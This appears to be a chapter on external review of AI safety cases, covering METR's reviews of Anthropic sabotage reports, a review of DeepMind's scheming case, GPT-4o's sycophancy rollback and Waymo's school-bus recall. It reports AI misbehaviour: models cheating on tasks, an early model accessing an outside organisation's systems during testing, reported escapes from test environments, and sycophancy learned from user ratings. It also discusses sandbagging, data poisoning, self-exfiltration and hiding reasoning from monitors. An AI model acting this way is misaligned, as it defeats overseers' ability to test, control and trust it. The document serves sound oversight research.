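Even a well-informed challenger may be ignored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives with concerns that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it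 is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues.

Under the September guidelines, an assigned dissenter with the same concern would be entitled to a reply. That might not have been enough, since the reply could have been that the release had to be on time. The dissenter has no veto and would have to persuade a senior leader who has one.

People also need to know that they will not lose their jobs for raising a concern in good faith. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during an investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. About a week after their dismissal, the three wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue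 that the abrupt dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts.

In the letter, all three also deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say they believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond their job mandates. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and says she asked IT to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, reported this within minutes. The three also say OpenAI never raised a rumoured allegation with them about sharing a board-level memo.

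In September, OpenAI presented its handling of internal concerns more favourably, listing "clearer rules for when to escalate concerns" among its recent safety improvements. Neither that statement nor the letter, which gives only the employees' side, establishes the reason for the dismissals. The dispute described in the letter is mostly about contact with outsiders and access to information, rather than objections to a particular safety case.

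The effect on other employees may not depend on who is right. Korbak and colleagues write that if conduct considered normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". They offer no evidence of how many people feel this way, but the effect is plausible, because someone who cannot tell which conversations are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its public commitment to embed independent auditors.

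Assigning somebody to write a dissent report may itself give them some protection, because finding fault becomes part of their job. A volunteer who sends the same objections to an executive lacks this protection. It is weaker if the dissenter's next promotion depends on the leader of the training run, just as the nurse would be less likely to report her three omissions if her manager had chosen the software.

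## Independent review of the whole case

The nurse who challenged the hospital's case and the medical director who accepted the remaining doubt about footers both work for the hospital, which has already paid for the software. Before the clinics start using the software, the hospital sends the whole case to a pharmacist and a safety engineer at another hospital, who gain nothing if the case passes.

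Independent reviewers need the underlying records as well as the finished document. If the supplier has blacked out a paragraph about how it trained the model, the reviewers have to see it or take someone's word that it doesn't matter. METR faced both problems when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk reports.

### Access to the evidence

Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 considered nine pathways to a catastrophe. In one, a model poisons the training data of its successors, and in another it copies itself to computers outside the company. METR received a draft on 20 August 2025 and published its review ten weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the other material Anthropic supplied: the draft internal review, sample data from earlier alignment assessments (tests for harmful goals or habits), and the evidence behind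 its decision that Opus 4 was below a capability threshold for autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions on which its verdict would depend. Two of these were that Anthropic had not quietly trained the model to do worse at tasks relevant to its safety thresholds, and that METR's access was good enough to get the model's best performance. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. METR asked the company to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could then object.

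Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If training penalises those signs, a model may stop writing them down without behaving any better. Anthropic first told METR that this training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report.

METR's question exposed the mistake only because Anthropic was willing to investigate. A developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It wanted to compare the checklist answers with interviews of employees who had not seen them, but completed only one interview before publication. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

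The review improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new.

### Four tests for redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove from the public report. METR used four tests:

1. Scope: what kind of information is missing, and how much?
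2. Justification: are the developer's stated reasons for removing it sound?
3. Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the developer's legitimate interests and the public's interest in knowing?
4. Materiality: does any missing passage bear on a point where the reviewer disagrees with the report?

In 2025, Anthropic made two sets of redactions that were material to METR's assessment. It removed its estimate of the increase in computing for Opus 4 and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that this information should stay private but recommended a summary, and the final report states that Anthropic gave METR the information.

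METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, applies the same tests to the report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR found that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that removing the fifth also protected the company's own security. It concluded that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm and add little to the public's understanding of the risk. However, part of one passage could have been published with little harm.

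These tests apply only to text that Anthropic removed from the report. The company also answered more than two dozen questions privately, and METR did not assess whether each answer should have been public. A developer could therefore pass all four tests by never putting awkward facts in its report.

### Which claims about Opus 4.6 passed

METR graded the claims in the Opus 4.6 report on three criteria. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim and expresses the right amount of confidence. Adequacy of information measures whether the developer explains its evidence clearly, without gaps that it could easily fill. Agreement measures whether METR thinks the claim is well supported, by the report or by anything else METR knows.

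METR also graded its objections as minor, significant or critical, the scale it later used for the staff survey. It found no critical issues, meaning ones that would probably affect the report's key conclusion.

| Claim in Anthropic's report | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
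| The risk is also low for other models within the report's scope | Significant issues | Not applicable | Mostly agree |
| Low risk on all eight pathways means low risk overall | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Risk is low on pathways 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, including escape from the company's computers | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Risk is low on pathways 1, 4 and 8: holding back on safety research, poisoning training data and sabotaging government decisions | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
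| Claim 1: Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 2: the alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| Claim 3: Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
| Claim 4: limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

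The "sufficient" grades in the information column mean that Anthropic described its evidence clearly. A clearly described experiment can still be too weak to support the claim.

Claim 3 matters more than its place in the table suggests. Claim 2 is only that the assessment found nothing. If the model could hide bad goals, the assessment would probably find nothing whether or not it had any, so a clean result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1. METR agreed with Claim 2 but was uncertain about Claim 3, so it could not put much weight on the clean result. Anthropic's argument about Pathways 1, 4 and 8 relied on the assessment, so those pathways lost marks for the same reason.

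METR was uncertain mainly because Anthropic had relied on artificial test scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as artificial, and because the model had misbehaved in ways that the assessment did not catch. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. METR used different software and checks for the two models, so the comparison is rough.

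Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's comments, and only the Claim 1 row of the table changed. In its February version, METR had graded Claim 1 as having a significant issue because Anthropic had argued mainly about reinforcement learning, while misaligned goals might also arise earlier in training. After the revision, METR raised the grade to "sufficient" and its agreement from "mostly agree" to "agree". Resolving the doubts about Claim 3 would have required new experiments, which are much harder to complete in three weeks than a better argument.

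### Facts that stayed in private correspondence

METR's reviews contain some facts that Anthropic's report does not. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments (the practice tasks in reinforcement learning) that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. People had then done a basic check of the missed environments and found no sign that they were more worrying than the rest. Based on this and other information, METR downgraded an issue about the scan from significant to minor.

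The human check mattered because scans may not fail at random. The environments where the scan failed might have been unusually complicated, and complicated tasks might offer more ways to gain power.

Anthropic also told METR that its own experiments on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems. Opus 4.6 was probably worse at this than the published score implied. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors.

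In other cases METR could say only that private information had settled an issue. For example, it had questioned why Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. Anthropic explained the cause and METR withdrew the objection, but the explanation is not public, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on this point.

METR was also more confident in its overall verdict because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic could not have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. It is also limited evidence about sabotage, which might cause damage much later.

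In January 2026, before the review began, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts for such incidents and missed this one. It found the transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

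The incident happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was still correct, and knowing about the incident might not have changed the verdict. But METR's reviewers were relying partly on the absence of reported problems, and nobody had yet searched the transcripts that contained evidence of problems.

### The review of Google DeepMind's case

Reviewers can also work mostly from public documents. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines an argument that Google DeepMind published about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield helped to develop, so the project is not an independent test of it.

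DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. The argument has two parts. First, to cause such harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it operates in. Second, tests on proxy tasks show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

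This argument has some advantages because DeepMind does not have to prove that the model's goals are good and needs only one of the two inabilities to hold. But the first part depends on an analogy with employees. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need the same level of skill to do so.

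Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and had an opportunity to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers proceeded as follows:

1. They studied safety cases and the Assurance 2.0 method.
2. Each read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would simply adopt the group's opinion.
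3. They checked the scope of the case, its purpose and its logic.
4. They built their own model of the system and of the company around it.
5. They worked out several ways in which a model used inside the company could cause severe harm.
6. Some weighed the evidence while others looked for counterexamples to the underlying theory.
7. They developed counter-cases.

Much of this work filled gaps in the published case. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" precisely, so the reviewers chose a threshold of about $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Android and Search.

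### Counterexamples and confirmation

The reviewers offered two counterexamples to the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, the people responsible used no stealth, but they had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

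The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's reported losses were less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm. DeepMind could reply that both were accidents at other companies, while its claim concerns deliberate harm under its own oversight. However, controls that let a harmful change through by mistake would not necessarily stop the same change if it were made deliberately. To answer the objection, DeepMind would need to describe its oversight in enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether such a change would get through. Barrett's team found only a short paragraph on the subject instead of the "threat modelling and examples" promised in the case.

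The reviewers also assessed how strongly the test results supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the two abilities. They asked whether the tasks were a reasonable proxy for each ability, whether the model had clearly done badly on them and whether the results would carry over to real use. They graded the support on a five-step verbal scale because they considered numerical likelihoods too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another.

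| Ability | That the model lacks it on DeepMind's tests | That the model lacks it in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth at the level of the most skilled humans | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |
| Basic situational awareness | Moderate confirmation | Weak confirmation |

DeepMind needs only one of the claims in the last column to be true, so two weakly supported claims are better than one. But both could fail for the same reason if the model deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests, or if it has better tools when deployed than it had in the tests.

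The two team members who did this weighing valued the discipline of looking at the evidence from several angles, but the team did not find the outputs directly useful. They recommend the weighing to other reviewers who have time.

### Three counter-cases

A counter-case goes further than a list of defeaters by combining the doubts into one argument. For example, the hospital's outside reviewers might start from the dates on the pharmacists' letters, add evidence that different clinics are busy in winter, and conclude that a clean sample from August does not support a claim about the whole year. They would not have to show that the software omits allergies to make this argument.

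Barrett's team wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument.

The first challenges the use of test results. The reviewers say that DeepMind had not proved the model was trying its best, that its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that its stealth tests overlapped more than their number suggested. They add that tests of a black-box model's behaviour could never justify such a high-stakes decision on their own. Nobody can prove from behaviour alone that a model did not hold back, so no case based entirely on such tests could meet this very demanding standard.

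The second counter-case concerns human oversight. An AI system can work faster than any employee and produce more than people can read, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. The people supervising it get tired, come under time pressure and may trust the system too readily. DeepMind had raised some of these doubts itself.

The third criticises DeepMind for offering evidence only about its product. In aviation, nuclear power and medical devices, companies must also show that their organisation and engineering process are sound. A test result describes the model only as it was when tested, but a sound process gives some reason to expect that the company will notice later changes in the model or its use.

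Whether these objections are fair depends partly on why DeepMind wrote the case. Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card cites the case alongside the statement that the model did not reach an alert threshold, which suggests that the case supported a deployment decision. But DeepMind's safety framework, published later, describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers could not tell whether the case was exploratory or meant to support deployment, and they applied the standards for a deployment decision.

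If DeepMind meant the case as research, it did not have to include a hazard log or a formal acceptance of residual risk. The counterexamples and the weak connection between tests and real use would be problems either way.

DeepMind had also been more open than most developers. It published its argument and tests, listed several defeaters and limited the case to immediate successor models within four months. The reviewers said DeepMind had deliberately worded its top claim broadly because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. They praised its clarity and said the gaps reflected the state of the field.

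Reviewers, especially the more experienced ones, had already noted many of the concerns during the first, independent reading. With closer contact, the team could have returned the case early and asked for the missing analysis. A developer in a hurry could get much of the benefit from a few experienced readers in the first week, but not the worked-out counter-cases.

### Assessments that start from the reviewer's question

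A reviewer can point out what is missing from a developer's case. METR, for example, thought the Opus 4.6 report should have stated its assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale with weaker safeguards. But the developer still chooses the main question.

METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published it in May 2026. METR chose the question, which was whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and keep it running despite efforts to stop it. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI.

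METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* organises the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concludes that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The companies could not veto this report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But they could redact their own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also withdraw silently before approving the release of any of their information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether any company besides the four that finished took part and withdrew, and a company with alarming results would have had the most reason to do so.

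METR acknowledges that, because it needed these companies' cooperation, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stands by its conclusions.

A separate assessment also puts less pressure on the developer to improve its own argument. Anthropic rewrote parts of its sabotage reports in response to METR's objections. After the Frontier Risk Report's verdict, the four companies had no published argument of their own to correct.

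### Closer access and heavier redaction

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its requirements for evaluators include expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding Anthropic shares.

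In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), written for a Japanese news site, Akinai Kanehiro reports that Anthropic gave six people from METR company hardware, a place to work and almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team. Kanehiro also reports that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis.

The first results came on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In its May review of the corresponding section for Opus 4.6, METR had accepted the conclusion but found the published evidence inadequate. This time it had extensive private data, and its disagreement about the threshold could affect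 what Anthropic has to do.

Readers can check little of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, in order to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say which findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

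This arrangement is reasonable if the reviewers' judgment is good, but it makes that judgment harder to test. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to combine it. Another expert might reach a different conclusion from the same material, but no other outsider can currently assess it publicly.

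A reviewer with deep access must also keep secrets safe. METR's *Updates* record two security incidents at METR in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes no sensitive information was reached.

### Independence, payment and power

METR is funded by donations and, according to its website, has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses a lot of free access to these companies' models, and it could not do most of the work described here without their cooperation. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so offending a company probably wouldn't threaten its finances, but losing access to models would still harm its work.

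The arrangements differ a good deal, even between engagements with the same developer.

| Engagement | Main access | Time | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on the pilot sabotage report, 2025 | Unredacted report, internal materials, checklist | Ten weeks | Could check for confidential information; changed nothing |
| METR on Opus 4.6, 2026 | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | Three weeks to the final draft | Could redact or veto; METR reworded one minor issue |
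| Barrett's team on DeepMind, 2026 | Public documents | Three months | Could comment on a draft |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Internal models and private information from four companies | One-month assessment window | Companies could redact or leave, but not veto |
| METR's tests of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Ten working days with the model, a questionnaire and an interview | Not stated | Could edit the summary |
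| METR on the misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal report only | Not stated | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| METR on research acceleration, November 2026 | Similar to an employee's | About three weeks after Anthropic announced the access | Redacted most of the key evidence; METR could disclose this |

METR (2026) did the Mythos 5.1 work without payment and drafted the summary, but Anthropic could edit it before both approved the text for the system card. The summary is therefore best read as an agreed statement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight. They started it before Anthropic announced the new access and expect different terms in future.

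None of these engagements gave the reviewers power to stop a release. Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were already in use when the reviews appeared. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only "in certain circumstances". Holden Karnofsky, a co-author of the pilot report, defended this by arguing that external reviews are experimental and the stakes are high. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could commission a review every time, since the reports do not coincide with a release and a bad review would not block a release.

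A favourable review also covers only the claims that the reviewers examined. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another part of the August risk report, which disclosed that filters against helping with biological weapons had been missing from contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports during that period, but those reports concerned what a model might do on its own initiative, so even a perfect review could have missed the problem.

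### What the law requires

Most outside review of frontier AI is still voluntary. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge gives auditors no legal right of access.

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, as the first state law to require such audits.

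In the European Union, companies can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. This testing is narrower than a review of the whole case. Evaluators could test a model well without asking whether severe harm really requires stealth, a question Barrett's team raised.

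Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. According to the publication Transformer, each would set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Either would give outside reviewers' findings legal force, which METR's findings have never had.

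Auditors will also need specific claims to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra points out that AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised to run, but deciding whether those tests support the company's conclusion takes the kind of judgment that left METR "uncertain" about Claim 3.

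## Turning objections from users and affected people into changes

The hospital asked outside reviewers to read the case, but clinic staff and patients will encounter the software's mistakes whether or not anyone asks for their opinion. Three weeks after the clinics start using the summaries, a pharmacist in the outpatient dispensary is about to hand over amoxicillin when the patient mentions that penicillin once gave her hives. The pharmacist, who had no part in the original test, opens the family doctor's letter and finds the words "hives after amoxicillin last spring" halfway through a paragraph about a chest infection. The summary omits them. She finds two more such omissions that afternoon and tells the safety team that the software drops allergies written in free text, meaning ordinary sentences.

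### From a message to a changed case

The team can take any objection through nine steps:

1. Receive it through a channel that the objector can find and use.
2. Record it in the objector's own words, with the date, an example and the software version.
3. Find the claim it bears on, or note that no claim covers it.
4. Judge its severity: how bad the harm could be, how many people face it and whether anything else would prevent it.
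5. Decide what to do and write down the reasons.
6. Change the system, the claim or both.
7. Retest.
8. Answer the objector.
9. Update the case.

The dispensary pharmacist's message is easy to record but harder to match to a claim. The top claim covers allergies stated in the letter's text, and a sentence about hives seems to count as one. But according to the sampling record, the two pharmacists who ran the test never saw such a sentence. The team had found letters that record an allergy by searching for a coded entry, which a family doctor picks from a list and the practice's software prints in the letter. The evidence therefore supports only a claim about coded allergies.

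To judge the severity, the two pharmacists read 2,000 letters with no coded entry. Sixty mention an allergy in a sentence, and the summaries leave out nine of those, or 15%. If 1,000 of every 10,000 letters have a coded entry, the other 9,000 would contain about 270 free-text allergies, and the software would omit about 40. That is about 32 omissions per 1,000 letters that record an allergy, more than thirty times the limit. The same day, the medical director tells clinic doctors to read in full every letter without a coded allergy. This applies to nine letters in ten, so it removes most of the software's benefit.

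The team could make its case valid again by adding the word "coded" to the top claim, but this would not make patients safer. The team rejects that option in writing and asks the supplier for a version that copies into the summary any sentence mentioning both a drug and a reaction.

To support a claim that the new version omits fewer than 1 in 1,000 free-text allergies, the pharmacists would need about 3,000 examples without an omission. Only 3% of the uncoded letters contain a free-text allergy, so they would have to read 100,000 letters. The team settles for a separate claim of fewer than 1 in 100, which takes about 300 such examples from 10,000 letters. At that limit the software would drop fewer than three free-text allergies in every 10,000 letters, instead of 40. The team also repeats the test on coded allergies, because the old report covered version 4.2.

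The written decision gives two reasons for accepting a limit ten times looser: free-text allergies are rarer, and doctors also ask patients about allergies before they prescribe. The dispensary pharmacist could reasonably disagree, but only if she sees these reasons, so the team's reply includes them, along with the test results and the name of the person who can reconsider the decision. The objection stays in the case as a defeater, linked to the new evidence, and the sampling record now states how the team searched for letters.

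A supplier might deny that the pharmacist had found a flaw. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design, and its definition of scope includes known limitations. If the supplier had listed free text as a limitation, it could argue that the software was working as designed. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition that includes breaches of an implicit safety policy. The hospital should prefer the broader definition, because a listed limitation can still put a patient at risk.

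### Who can object, and what they are owed

| Channel | Who can use it | What reply they are owed | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation when the team sets its claims | People the team invites | Whatever the team has promised | Some documented design changes, mostly from experts |
| Complaints and appeals | Users and affected people who notice a problem | Depends on the law and on who complains; a regulator can demand an answer | Software changes and a recall in the Austin case below |
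| Flaw disclosure | Mainly researchers who know where to report | Depends on the recipient's policy | About 30 years of practice in software security, but little measurement for AI |
| Public consultation | Anyone, while it is open | Public bodies may have a duty to consider responses; a company usually has none | Little about particular systems |

Objections are easiest to address when users and affected people raise them while helping to write the claims. If a dispensary pharmacist had helped to write the hospital's top claim, she could have asked about free text before anyone chose a sample. The Turing Institute's method includes such discussions, but its finance case had no evidence of feedback from stakeholders.

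Longpre and colleagues give a better-documented example, although it concerns a form for reporting flaws rather than an AI system. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations on its design. Security researchers tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and found ambiguous terms and questions with no "unknown" option. The team fixed these problems and published a list of the changes. The people consulted were all experts, mainly from North American and European organisations, so this is weak evidence that patients or passengers could have the same influence.

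People can complain only about problems they notice. An appeal goes further than a complaint because it asks somebody to reconsider a decision. European data protection law lets people contest some decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, but this right probably wouldn't help the hospital's patient, since a doctor chose her prescription.

Researchers who find flaws in an AI system can follow a practice from cybersecurity and tell the vendor privately, allow time for a fix, and only then publish. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems for AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that many AI researchers did not know their options for reporting flaws. Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but to identify the system, most ask only for the model's name or leave further details to an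 open text box. A developer also needs to know which version the reporter used and how they accessed it, for example through a website or another company's product.

A flaw in one model may also affect others, but developers rarely pass reports on to competitors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that route reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged "Llama 3.3". It also recommends legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, which lets a reporter send one form to several developers and databases. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

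Public consultation reaches the most people, but respondents usually comment on a proposal or policy before there is a system to test. When a public body consults, English courts expect it to do so while its proposals can still change, and to consider the responses conscientiously. A company that publishes a questionnaire about its chatbot has no such general duty.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o's sycophantic update

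OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had become excessively flattering and supported users' delusions. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

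OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) gives the company's explanation. In training, a model learns to write answers that score well on a set of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

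Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which no one explicitly flagged in the hands-on testing. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. The results of its other tests were generally good, as were those of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI launched the update because those users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over its testers.

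The A/B result was weak evidence that the update was good for users. People who enjoy flattery would probably have liked a sycophantic model at least as much as a balanced one, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1 or below it. User ratings had also helped cause the problem, so a second set of user ratings was a poor check on it. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from people who knew how OpenAI wanted the model to behave.

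OpenAI announced several changes to its launch review:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or personality, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the review.
- Some updates get an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers give feedback before launch.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

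The most important change is to what can block a launch, because it would have let OpenAI act on the testers' doubt without waiting for quantitative evidence. But OpenAI still decides which doubts are serious enough to block a launch, and the post sets no deadlines that outsiders could use to check whether it keeps its promises.

Users' objections probably contributed to the withdrawal, though OpenAI was also watching internal signals and did not publish how many people complained. The company could act within days because the previous version still existed. Similarly, the hospital's doctors can go back to reading letters.

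### Waymo cars and Austin's school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm out and lights flashing. The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. A contractor screens the video, and the district's police decide whether to send the vehicle's owner a citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. In autumn 2025, some of these citations went to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

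Bus drivers in the Austin school district had not reported Waymo cars passing their buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district reviewed its footage only after a Waymo car passed a school bus in Atlanta. The Atlanta incident also led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation on 17 October. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Philip Koopman argues that the recorded cases are probably a small part of the total, because many districts have no cameras on their buses.

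Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why some Waymo cars failed to stay stopped for school buses. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was obstructing the bus, and drove on. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. On 30 October a company committee approved an urgent fix, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

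Waymo wrote to the Austin school district (Austin ISD) on 5 November that software updates were in place. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a 20 November letter, counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

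The five later violations do not prove that the fix failed, because some cars did not have it until 17 November. Waymo says the last citation it linked to the defect was on 14 November. But the company had reassured the district before all the cars had the fix, and the district reasonably concluded that the fix did not work.

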